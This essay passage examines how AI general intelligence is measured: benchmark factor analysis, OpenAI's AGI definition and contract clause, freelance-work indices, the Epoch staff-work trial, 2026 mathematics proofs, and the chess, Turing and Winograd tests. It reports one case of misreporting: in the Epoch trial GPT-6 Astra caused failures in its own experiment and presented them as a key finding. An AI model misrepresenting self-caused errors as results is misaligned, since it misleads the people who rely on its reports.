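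Krakauer added the dimension of time. He collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models that had scores on all five main tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then took four of those tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, and analysed each period separately:

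| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built bigger models with more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers later began to specialize, and reasoning models arrived. This is plausible, but the last figure is based on four models, and he acknowledges that a second factor cannot be confirmed. The leading models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of these tests by then. Near the maximum, score differences are small and partly due to chance, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

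He also removed the general component from the five main tests. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concluded that, apart from their general ability, models trade strength in one area for weakness in another. But the calculation itself produces an average of about −0.25, whatever the models are like, because the five tests contribute almost equally to the component and each model's five remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. These results are more interesting, though 19 models are few to base them on.

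### Why models are a poor sample

If someone measured the shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill of children aged four to sixteen, all three would correlate strongly, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that mostly reflected age.

Language models have a similar problem. New ones are better at nearly everything because developers build them to be, and in Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five main tests. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77%, so release dates don't fully explain the general factor. But models also differ in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large public collection of scores appeared to be mainly a proxy for model size.

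The models in these studies are also not independent cases. They learn from much of the same internet text, mostly use the same basic design, and come from companies that try to do well on the same tests. Some are slight variants of one another. A sample of 591 models may therefore contain far fewer than 591 separate pieces of evidence, and the models' similarities could produce correlations that would disappear among systems built in other ways.

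Even with a perfect sample, the 90% figure would not measure how close any model is to AGI. The general factor, g, describes how consistently systems that do better on one test also do better on others, and its strength does not depend on how good the systems are. If every model in a study had scored 20 points lower on every test, the correlations would be the same.

### Whether weak tests can still predict

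A defender of benchmarks can accept much of this and reply that a score may be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. Doctors rate newborn babies on the Apgar score, which adds up points for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues mention it as a sensible composite whose parts need not correlate. In the same way, a benchmark could track progress and help predict what a model will do without measuring any single ability.

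Kearns built a statistical model in which a system's size influences its capabilities, and these determine its scores, apart from measurement error. The model predicted scores on tests left out of its data more accurately than earlier methods that went more directly from size or old scores to new ones. Scores on some tests therefore contain information about scores on others. But the model was only used to predict benchmark scores, so it is unclear how well it would predict performance outside benchmarks.

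Some evidence points the other way. Dhar and colleagues compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their places on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that the two often disagreed. This shows that ARC-AGI is a poor guide to what users like, but its makers never claimed otherwise. Reynolds cites a more troubling result by Jung and colleagues, who gave models questionnaires that psychologists use to study human attitudes. The models' ranking on the questionnaires did not match their ranking by behaviour in corresponding tasks, and for racism and sexism the two rankings were negatively correlated. This is a reason for caution about tests borrowed from psychology, although the study concerned attitudes, not abilities.

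Better prediction studies could settle much of this dispute. Following Reynolds, such a study would need many separately developed systems, each with benchmark scores and results on the same set of new tasks. Hundreds of answers from one model would not be enough, because its benchmark score is the same for all of them and cannot explain why it fails some tasks and not others. To support a claim about future models, researchers would have to base their predictions on older systems and test them on newer ones. Claims about new kinds of work would require holding back whole kinds of task for the final test.

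The scores should also predict better than a model's release date and size do, or there would be little reason to run the benchmark. If one overall score passed this test for many very different kinds of task, and predicted better than specialized scores, the case for a general ability would be much stronger. Thomson's overlapping skills could still explain the result. That would hardly matter for most practical purposes, but it would matter to people who think intelligence depends on how a system works.

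### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks better studies would not help, because the idea of general intelligence behind AGI has no real content. He accepts g as a statistic about people, and compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but does not explain how a car moves. But he thinks people define AGI either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or as an almost magical power to solve any problem.

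Pinker defines intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in some environment. By this definition, whether a basketball tactic is clever depends on whether the team wants to win or lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that progress in AI will bring better gadgets rather than an all-purpose mind. He sees no reason the best automatic driver should also be good at looking after children.

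Pinker made this argument when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and his prediction about gadgets has held up poorly, since a single model can now write software, translate and solve olympiad problems. His argument about the concept of general intelligence needs a separate answer. Legg and Hutter start from almost the same definition of intelligence as Pinker and then average performance over environments, which gives general intelligence a definite meaning without treating it as magic. Pinker could object that their result depends on how they weight the environments, and nobody has to accept their weights.

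Dhar and colleagues run into the same difficulty from the other direction. They would keep only generality, which they define as:

generality of model M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is how well M does at task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how likely each task is to come up. In one of their examples, robots play handball, badminton and polo. A robot that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 at these has a generality of 0.63 when the three sports are equally common, but only 0.26 when polo makes up 80% of the matches and the other two share the rest. Someone still has to choose Q, and Raji and colleagues' question about who decides what goes into the museum applies to that choice too.

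This makes general intelligence a relative concept, but it can still be a meaningful one. Physical fitness also depends on which activities one counts, involves many parts of the body, and has no natural unit, yet it still makes sense to say that a decathlete is fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs. Pinker's argument is strong against the idea of a mind that could achieve any goal anywhere. It is much weaker against AGI defined as matching the range of things people can do, because one person can already drive, translate and look after children.

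Krakauer would also put less emphasis on AGI, but for a different reason. He would rather ask how many independent dimensions are needed to describe what humans, animals and machines can do, and which dimensions each covers. Two very capable systems might then have little in common, and there would be no single scale for judging whether either had reached AGI.

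## The view that real work and discoveries are the evidence

Some AI companies and researchers regard even a well-designed test as a stand-in for what people want to know, which is whether a machine can do useful work or discover something new. They prefer to examine the work and the discoveries directly, which avoids several problems with benchmarks. A client who receives a usable building plan does not need a theory connecting it to a test score, and a model cannot have memorized the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved.

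### OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money they bring in. The range of valuable work also changes over time. Machines took over most spinning and threshing long ago, and people moved on to other jobs. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, referring to systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

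For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows this clause through the companies' announcements. The wording of OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

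That threshold is precise but a poor measure of intelligence. A company with a huge market could reach it with a fairly modest system, and a company with a far more capable system could miss it if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

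This arrangement lasted about six months. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. According to an article that Siegler quotes, Greg Brockman told reporters in September that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI can therefore announce an "AGI era" without asking any panel. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, also said in September that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test.

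### Freelance projects as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most tests to the charter's definition. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work and sold the researchers a copy. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken more than 100 hours. An AI agent receives the written brief and input files and has to return finished work.

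Three people then compare this work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The researchers considered detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next.

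The success rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, using an improved harness. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

For anyone who accepts the charter's definition, these figures matter more than Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The model that Brockman linked to AGI did about a fifth of the projects to a professional standard, which is not "most" of them. Fable 5.2 did about two fifths. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, calls it "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

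Even a score of 100% would not meet the definition, because the index leaves out physical work, teamwork and work that requires talking to a client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without being tuned to those jobs, would probably have many of the general skills people use to learn new ones.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but even careless judges will mostly agree when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, so the 94.4% is weak evidence that the judgments behind the 41.3% are reliable.

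### How GDPval differs

OpenAI's GDPval tests professional work with separate tasks instead of whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, whereas judges for the Remote Labor Index know which work is the freelancer's.

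In autumn 2025 the leading models were close to human level on GDPval but near zero on the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible, because a project usually fails if any important part fails. An agent with an independent 70% chance of doing each part of a ten-part project acceptably would complete the whole project less than 3% of the time. GDPval is therefore better at showing where a model can help a professional, while the Remote Labor Index is better at showing whether a model can complete a project without one.

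Researchers also disagree about which work to test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against selecting fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and its designers deliberately left out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy the most expensive model, but a claim about *most* valuable work needs a sample that includes ordinary jobs too.

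### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the models to the standard they expect of a colleague. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

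In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that a task done to 65% has still failed, since they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one case, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

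A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard for employees either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

The 17-point gap may be partly because an overall index can hide opposite strengths. Lee found this with the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on the overall index, but 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering.

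The kind of task probably matters too. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. If two models are equally good at clearly defined work, an index made mostly of such tasks cannot show which is better at work that calls for judgment.

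The trial is good evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can differ a lot in usefulness, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would be the more useful model for another employer. The trial was small, so one or two types of task could account for much of the gap.

### The mathematics results of 2026

An unsolved problem is in one respect an ideal hidden test, because even the examiners do not know the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. Because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts, the release is better evidence than a list of successes alone. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the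 proofs and repaired 14 others.

One of the results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points in a vertical strip where the real part of s lies between 0 and 1. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

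Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the strip's edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

This means the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem keeps the error below about 10^70, while the full Riemann hypothesis would keep it below about 10^40.

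The 199-page proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function, so a mathematician can quickly confirm that the computer checked the right claim. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had regarded such a result as "complete science fiction".

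Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. He announced the result in four pages and published a formal proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The ranking is based on how often papers mention each problem.

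These results rule out the possibility that the models had memorized the answers. It is less clear how much credit the models deserve, because Alpöge is an expert who worked with them, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its proofs.

### Whether the models only recombine known techniques

Critics of language models often argued that they only recombine existing human work. For a while the mathematical evidence seemed consistent with this. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were asking what made those problems unusual. Gary Marcus and his co-authors had dismissed some of them as obscure. The October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the models' success is no longer limited to one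 kind of problem.

Only a minority of the models' successes were counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight to find. Leech and colleagues put the share at 78 of the 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade.

Some of the proofs, however, do recombine known techniques. The paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers of a particular kind, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two problems used a construction he had used in his own work. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" because the problems were so far apart, and said that mathematicians also tend to apply the same few tricks again and again.

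The critics may therefore be right that models work largely by combining known techniques. But if that method can prove a theorem that generations of specialists could not, a model's use of it does not show that the model lacks intelligence.

Their claim is a stronger objection to the idea that a model can do everything a mathematician does. People posed the problems, and solving them does not show whether a model could find a fruitful new question or invent a concept that reorganizes a field.

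Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". Some of the new papers do badly by that standard. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it outright. Unintelligibility is a serious defect in a paper, but it reflects how well the model explains proofs more than how well it finds them.

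### What output reveals about ability

Useful work and discovery do not always go together. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas. So a model could solve a famous problem and add almost nothing to its company's profits.

Economic output also depends on price. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure that makes this explicit, called autoflation, the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of a fixed set of projects:

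autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

If no AI can do a project, its AI cost counts as infinite. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for each of two projects, and an AI can do one of them for $20. The AI can do half the projects, and autoflation is 1 − 220/400, or 45%. If the AI's price rises to $250, autoflation falls to zero, although the AI is as capable as before. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

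Law and habit can also keep a capable machine from making money. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, a machine's skill at choosing drugs brings in no revenue. Small improvements can also have large economic effects. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand a task over once a model reaches the full standard, but until then someone has to find and correct its mistakes. Revenue may therefore lag behind ability for years and then jump. These are strong objections to the $100 billion threshold, but much weaker ones to the Remote Labor Index's success rate, which measures the quality of the work whether or not anyone would buy it.

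Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, because few of them have anything like Lean. In mathematics, a system can try many arguments and keep one that passes Lean's check, but no program can verify a historical explanation or a diplomatic strategy. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent an AI training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Success in machine learning is easy to measure, so a lack of checkable answers cannot fully explain this result. Slow and expensive experiments may also contribute. These early results concern a single technique, however, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

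A model may also fail at a job because it lacks access to something, as a capable new employee would without the password to the shared files or anyone to ask about the assignment. The software around a model can also affect its results. In the first Remote Labor Index results, GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer screen, though the difference is only about two projects.

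Researchers can test this explanation by supplying what was missing and repeating the task. The explanation does not account for every failure. In the Epoch trial, Astra had set the output limit itself and still mistook the resulting failures for a discovery about other models.

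## Whether a passed test was a bad test: chess, the Turing test and Winograd schemas

The five views conflict most openly when a machine does something that experts had said would require intelligence. The experts can then accept that the machine is intelligent or decide that the task was easier than they had thought. They have usually done the latter and moved on to another test. Critics accuse them of moving the goalposts to avoid the evidence, and the experts reply that they have corrected a mistake about what the task required.

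Researchers call it the AI effect when people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* as a recurring pattern in the field. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as "just computation". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed a short version of the idea in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "Tesler's theorem", which defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

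These remarks describe how people react but do not show that the reaction is wrong. A doctor who stops relying on a blood test after learning that it is often positive in healthy people has also changed her standard after seeing the results, and she is right to do so.

### Chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon foresaw the dispute in 1950, in the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that solving this problem would force people either to admit "the possibility of mechanized thinking" or to restrict their concept of thinking further (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

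In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the line to a later article by Simon and William Chase.) The claim was reasonable at the time, because a program could not examine every line of play to the end. A typical game offers about 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns, which gives more than 10^130 possible lines. A machine therefore seemed to need something like a person's sense of which moves are worth thinking about.

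Hofstadter went further in 1979. He predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. Such a program might refuse to play because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by 3.5 games to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, explain how they built it. The machine looked ahead through possible sequences of moves, gave each position at the end of a sequence a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that both sides would play as well as possible. In simplified form, the value V of a position is:

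- its score, if the position is at the limit of the search
- the highest V among the positions Deep Blue can move to, if it is Deep Blue's turn
- the lowest V among the positions the opponent can move to, if it is the opponent's turn

Suppose Deep Blue can move a knight or a rook. After the knight move, the opponent can choose between replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5. After the rook move, the replies lead to +1 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for Deep Blue, so the knight move is worth −5 and the rook move is worth 0. Deep Blue therefore moves the rook.

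Deep Blue had 480 special chips and examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches against Kasparov. In three minutes it could typically check every line of play about six moves ahead for each player, and it followed forcing sequences further. It scored positions using more than 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. Campbell and his colleagues had spent most of the time since their 1996 match with Kasparov improving these features, partly to fix weaknesses he had exposed.

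Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. Kasparov won the 1996 match but lost its opening game, and soon afterwards Hofstadter told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought," adding that he now realized it didn't. The remark appears in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times story. In the same article, Simon took the other option Shannon had offered and said that Deep Blue did think, because it could recognize useless lines and discard them. He also admitted a mistake. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years, and he had expected it to win by selective search rather than brute force.

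The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. So did Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, which argued that when a calculator does a sum, "We conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind." The forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested playing the board game go or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit. Machines have since mastered go. If people choose each new test only because machines still fail it, critics have a fair complaint that the goalposts keep moving.

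A better argument came from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was not intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not even discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the popular argument that it merely searched "blindly", because the individual steps of any intelligent machine would look just as blind, as do the operations of single neurons. A grandmaster may find a move by unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, and people call this insight, but a program that did the same thing openly would look laborious even if it played just as well.

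McDermott's point is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a system as "just computation", and equally to Vannacci's demand for behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain.

Hofstadter and McDermott compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that claiming Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like claiming an aeroplane doesn't fly because its wings don't flap. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether "thinking" refers to the result, like "flying", or to one way of achieving it, like "flapping".

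The case of chess does not depend on that question. If only a general intelligence could become champion, the champion should have been able to do other things, which anyone could check. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, learn, say what checkmate was, or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. The 1997 version differed mainly in its speed and how it scored positions. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was therefore wrong, and dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was right.

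Some researchers had also grown unhappy with computer chess well before Kasparov's defeat. In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science, and noted that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as its opponent. Ensmenger thinks the search methods that won tournaments also distracted researchers from more general approaches to AI.

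### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a person and a machine each use typed messages to try to convince an interrogator that they are human. He expected that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes. He also expected some people to reject the idea of thinking machines out of fear, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection.

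In 2014 organizers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The 30% threshold came from Turing's forecast of progress, which he hadn't proposed as a pass mark. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) cite Goostman as a "clearly non-intelligent" winner and an example of what was wrong with such contests.

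Later experiments were much more careful. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each participant talk to a single partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used Turing's three-party arrangement. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, knowing that exactly one was human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which one it was. The study was randomized, and they had registered their plan in advance. They ran it separately with students at their university and with paid participants online.

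Some of the models received a persona prompt, an instruction to play a human character with a particular writing style. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system as the human.

| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
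| GPT-4o | 21% |

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* adds that nearly 500 people took part across the experiments and that models also passed as human in a replication with 15-minute conversations.

Interrogators had to pick one of the two as the human, so a perfect imitation of a person would win half the time. LLaMa's 56% was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. GPT-4.5's 73% is stranger, because interrogators would have been right nearly three times out of four if they had reversed their verdicts. They could evidently detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and a real person, but took the machine's behaviour as the more human.

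Cameron Jones wrote on X that the study was "pretty strong evidence" that language models pass the test, according to Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*. His co-author Benjamin Bergen (not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary) accepts that they passed but thinks the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. He thinks the models passed partly by making mistakes that a person would make. Chen and colleagues count conversation at this level as evidence of general intelligence, but place it in the lowest of their three tiers.

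The figures support Benjamin Bergen's reading. GPT-4o knows much more than ELIZA and reasons far better, yet interrogators judged it human no more often. The same GPT-4.5 model succeeded twice as often when prompted to adopt a persona. A defender can rightly reply that an actor also needs to be told which part to play, and that the prompt could not have worked unless the model could already carry it out. But the people who wrote the prompt had worked out what would seem human in a short chat, and Bergen thinks the models may be less good at working that out for themselves.

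People also raised these doubts before a machine passed the Turing test. In 1981, Block published his objection about a machine that looks up its replies. Jones and Bergen reported in 2024 that style and social or emotional cues mattered more to their participants than traditional signs of intelligence. Time's *Can Machines Think?*, written after Kasparov's 1996 match, predicted that people would go on arguing about whether computers think even if one passed the test.

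But the pass should still count as some evidence of intelligence. The same article said that small talk was much harder for computers than chess, and that a machine would need some common sense to pass. A modern model can hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject, which no program could do in 1996. Ordinary use shows this much more clearly than the test does, because a system can get through five minutes of chat mainly on its manner.

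### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, wanted a test of understanding that would be easier to mark than Turing's and harder to fake. In 2010 he proposed one based on pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the sentence with "large" and the suitcase in the one with "small". People see this at once because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in his 1972 thesis.

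The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would give the same answer to both sentences of a pair and be right about only one, so its expected score is 50%. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences.

A program could still exploit the changed word, so Levesque ruled out pairs in which simple word associations would give the answer. In one rejected example, a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The words "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could choose the racecar without understanding anything about overtaking. Levesque also excluded pairs in which only one noun could sensibly go with the changed word, such as women and pills with the word "pregnant".

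Ernest Davis wrote most of the early schemas, about three an hour. At a contest in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems, and none did much better than chance. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

The successful programs were language models trained on large amounts of text and then, usually, on similar pronoun problems. Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 of the test's 273 sentences that a program could solve by word association, despite Levesque's rule against such sentences. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

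But those 37 sentences cannot explain the rise. A program that got all of them right and guessed on the other 236 would score (37 + 118) / 273, or about 57%, on average. Elazar and colleagues suspected that subtler clues, lenient scoring and information from the training data had also raised the scores. When they changed the test and the training to correct for these, the models' scores fell significantly. This drop is better evidence that the original scores overstated what the models could do, though it does not show that the models had learned nothing useful.

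*WinoGrande* (2019) tried to repair the test. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences for it, with instructions to avoid word associations, and other workers checked the results. *WinoGrande* then filtered the sentences to remove statistical clues that models could exploit. Davis, Gary Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, who had worked on the original challenge or its later history, gave feedback.

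People scored 94% on the new test, and the best early model scored 79.1%. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 later reached 87.5%. The repair therefore made the test harder for a few years, but a high score still raised the same question as before. Kocijan and colleagues also judged that many of the new sentences were flawed and fell well short of Levesque's rules.

Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern, but not Levesque, were among the five people who declared the original challenge defeated in 2022. The five concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, but had failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to choose the right noun, because people seem to use it, and they now called this a mistake.

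The same five researchers had reviewed the challenge two years earlier. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) still described the examples as designed to require, in principle, a deep understanding of the text. A model had already reached 90% by then, so their public verdict changed after machines had passed the test, which is the pattern critics complain about.

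They did have evidence for the change. Language models still often gave nonsensical answers, and models that chose the right noun often could not give or even recognize the right explanation. The test also covered only part of common sense. A hundred sentences are enough to distinguish a program that guesses from a person who gets 95%, but the collection had only one schema about what people know about each other's beliefs, and almost nothing about crafts such as knitting.

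This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Deep Blue, which could only choose chess moves. A model that makes silly mistakes may still have a good deal of common sense. The verdict was also about the models of that time. By 2026 the best models answered nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions correctly on a single try, so the failures of 2022 are a poor guide to current systems.

### The charge of dogma

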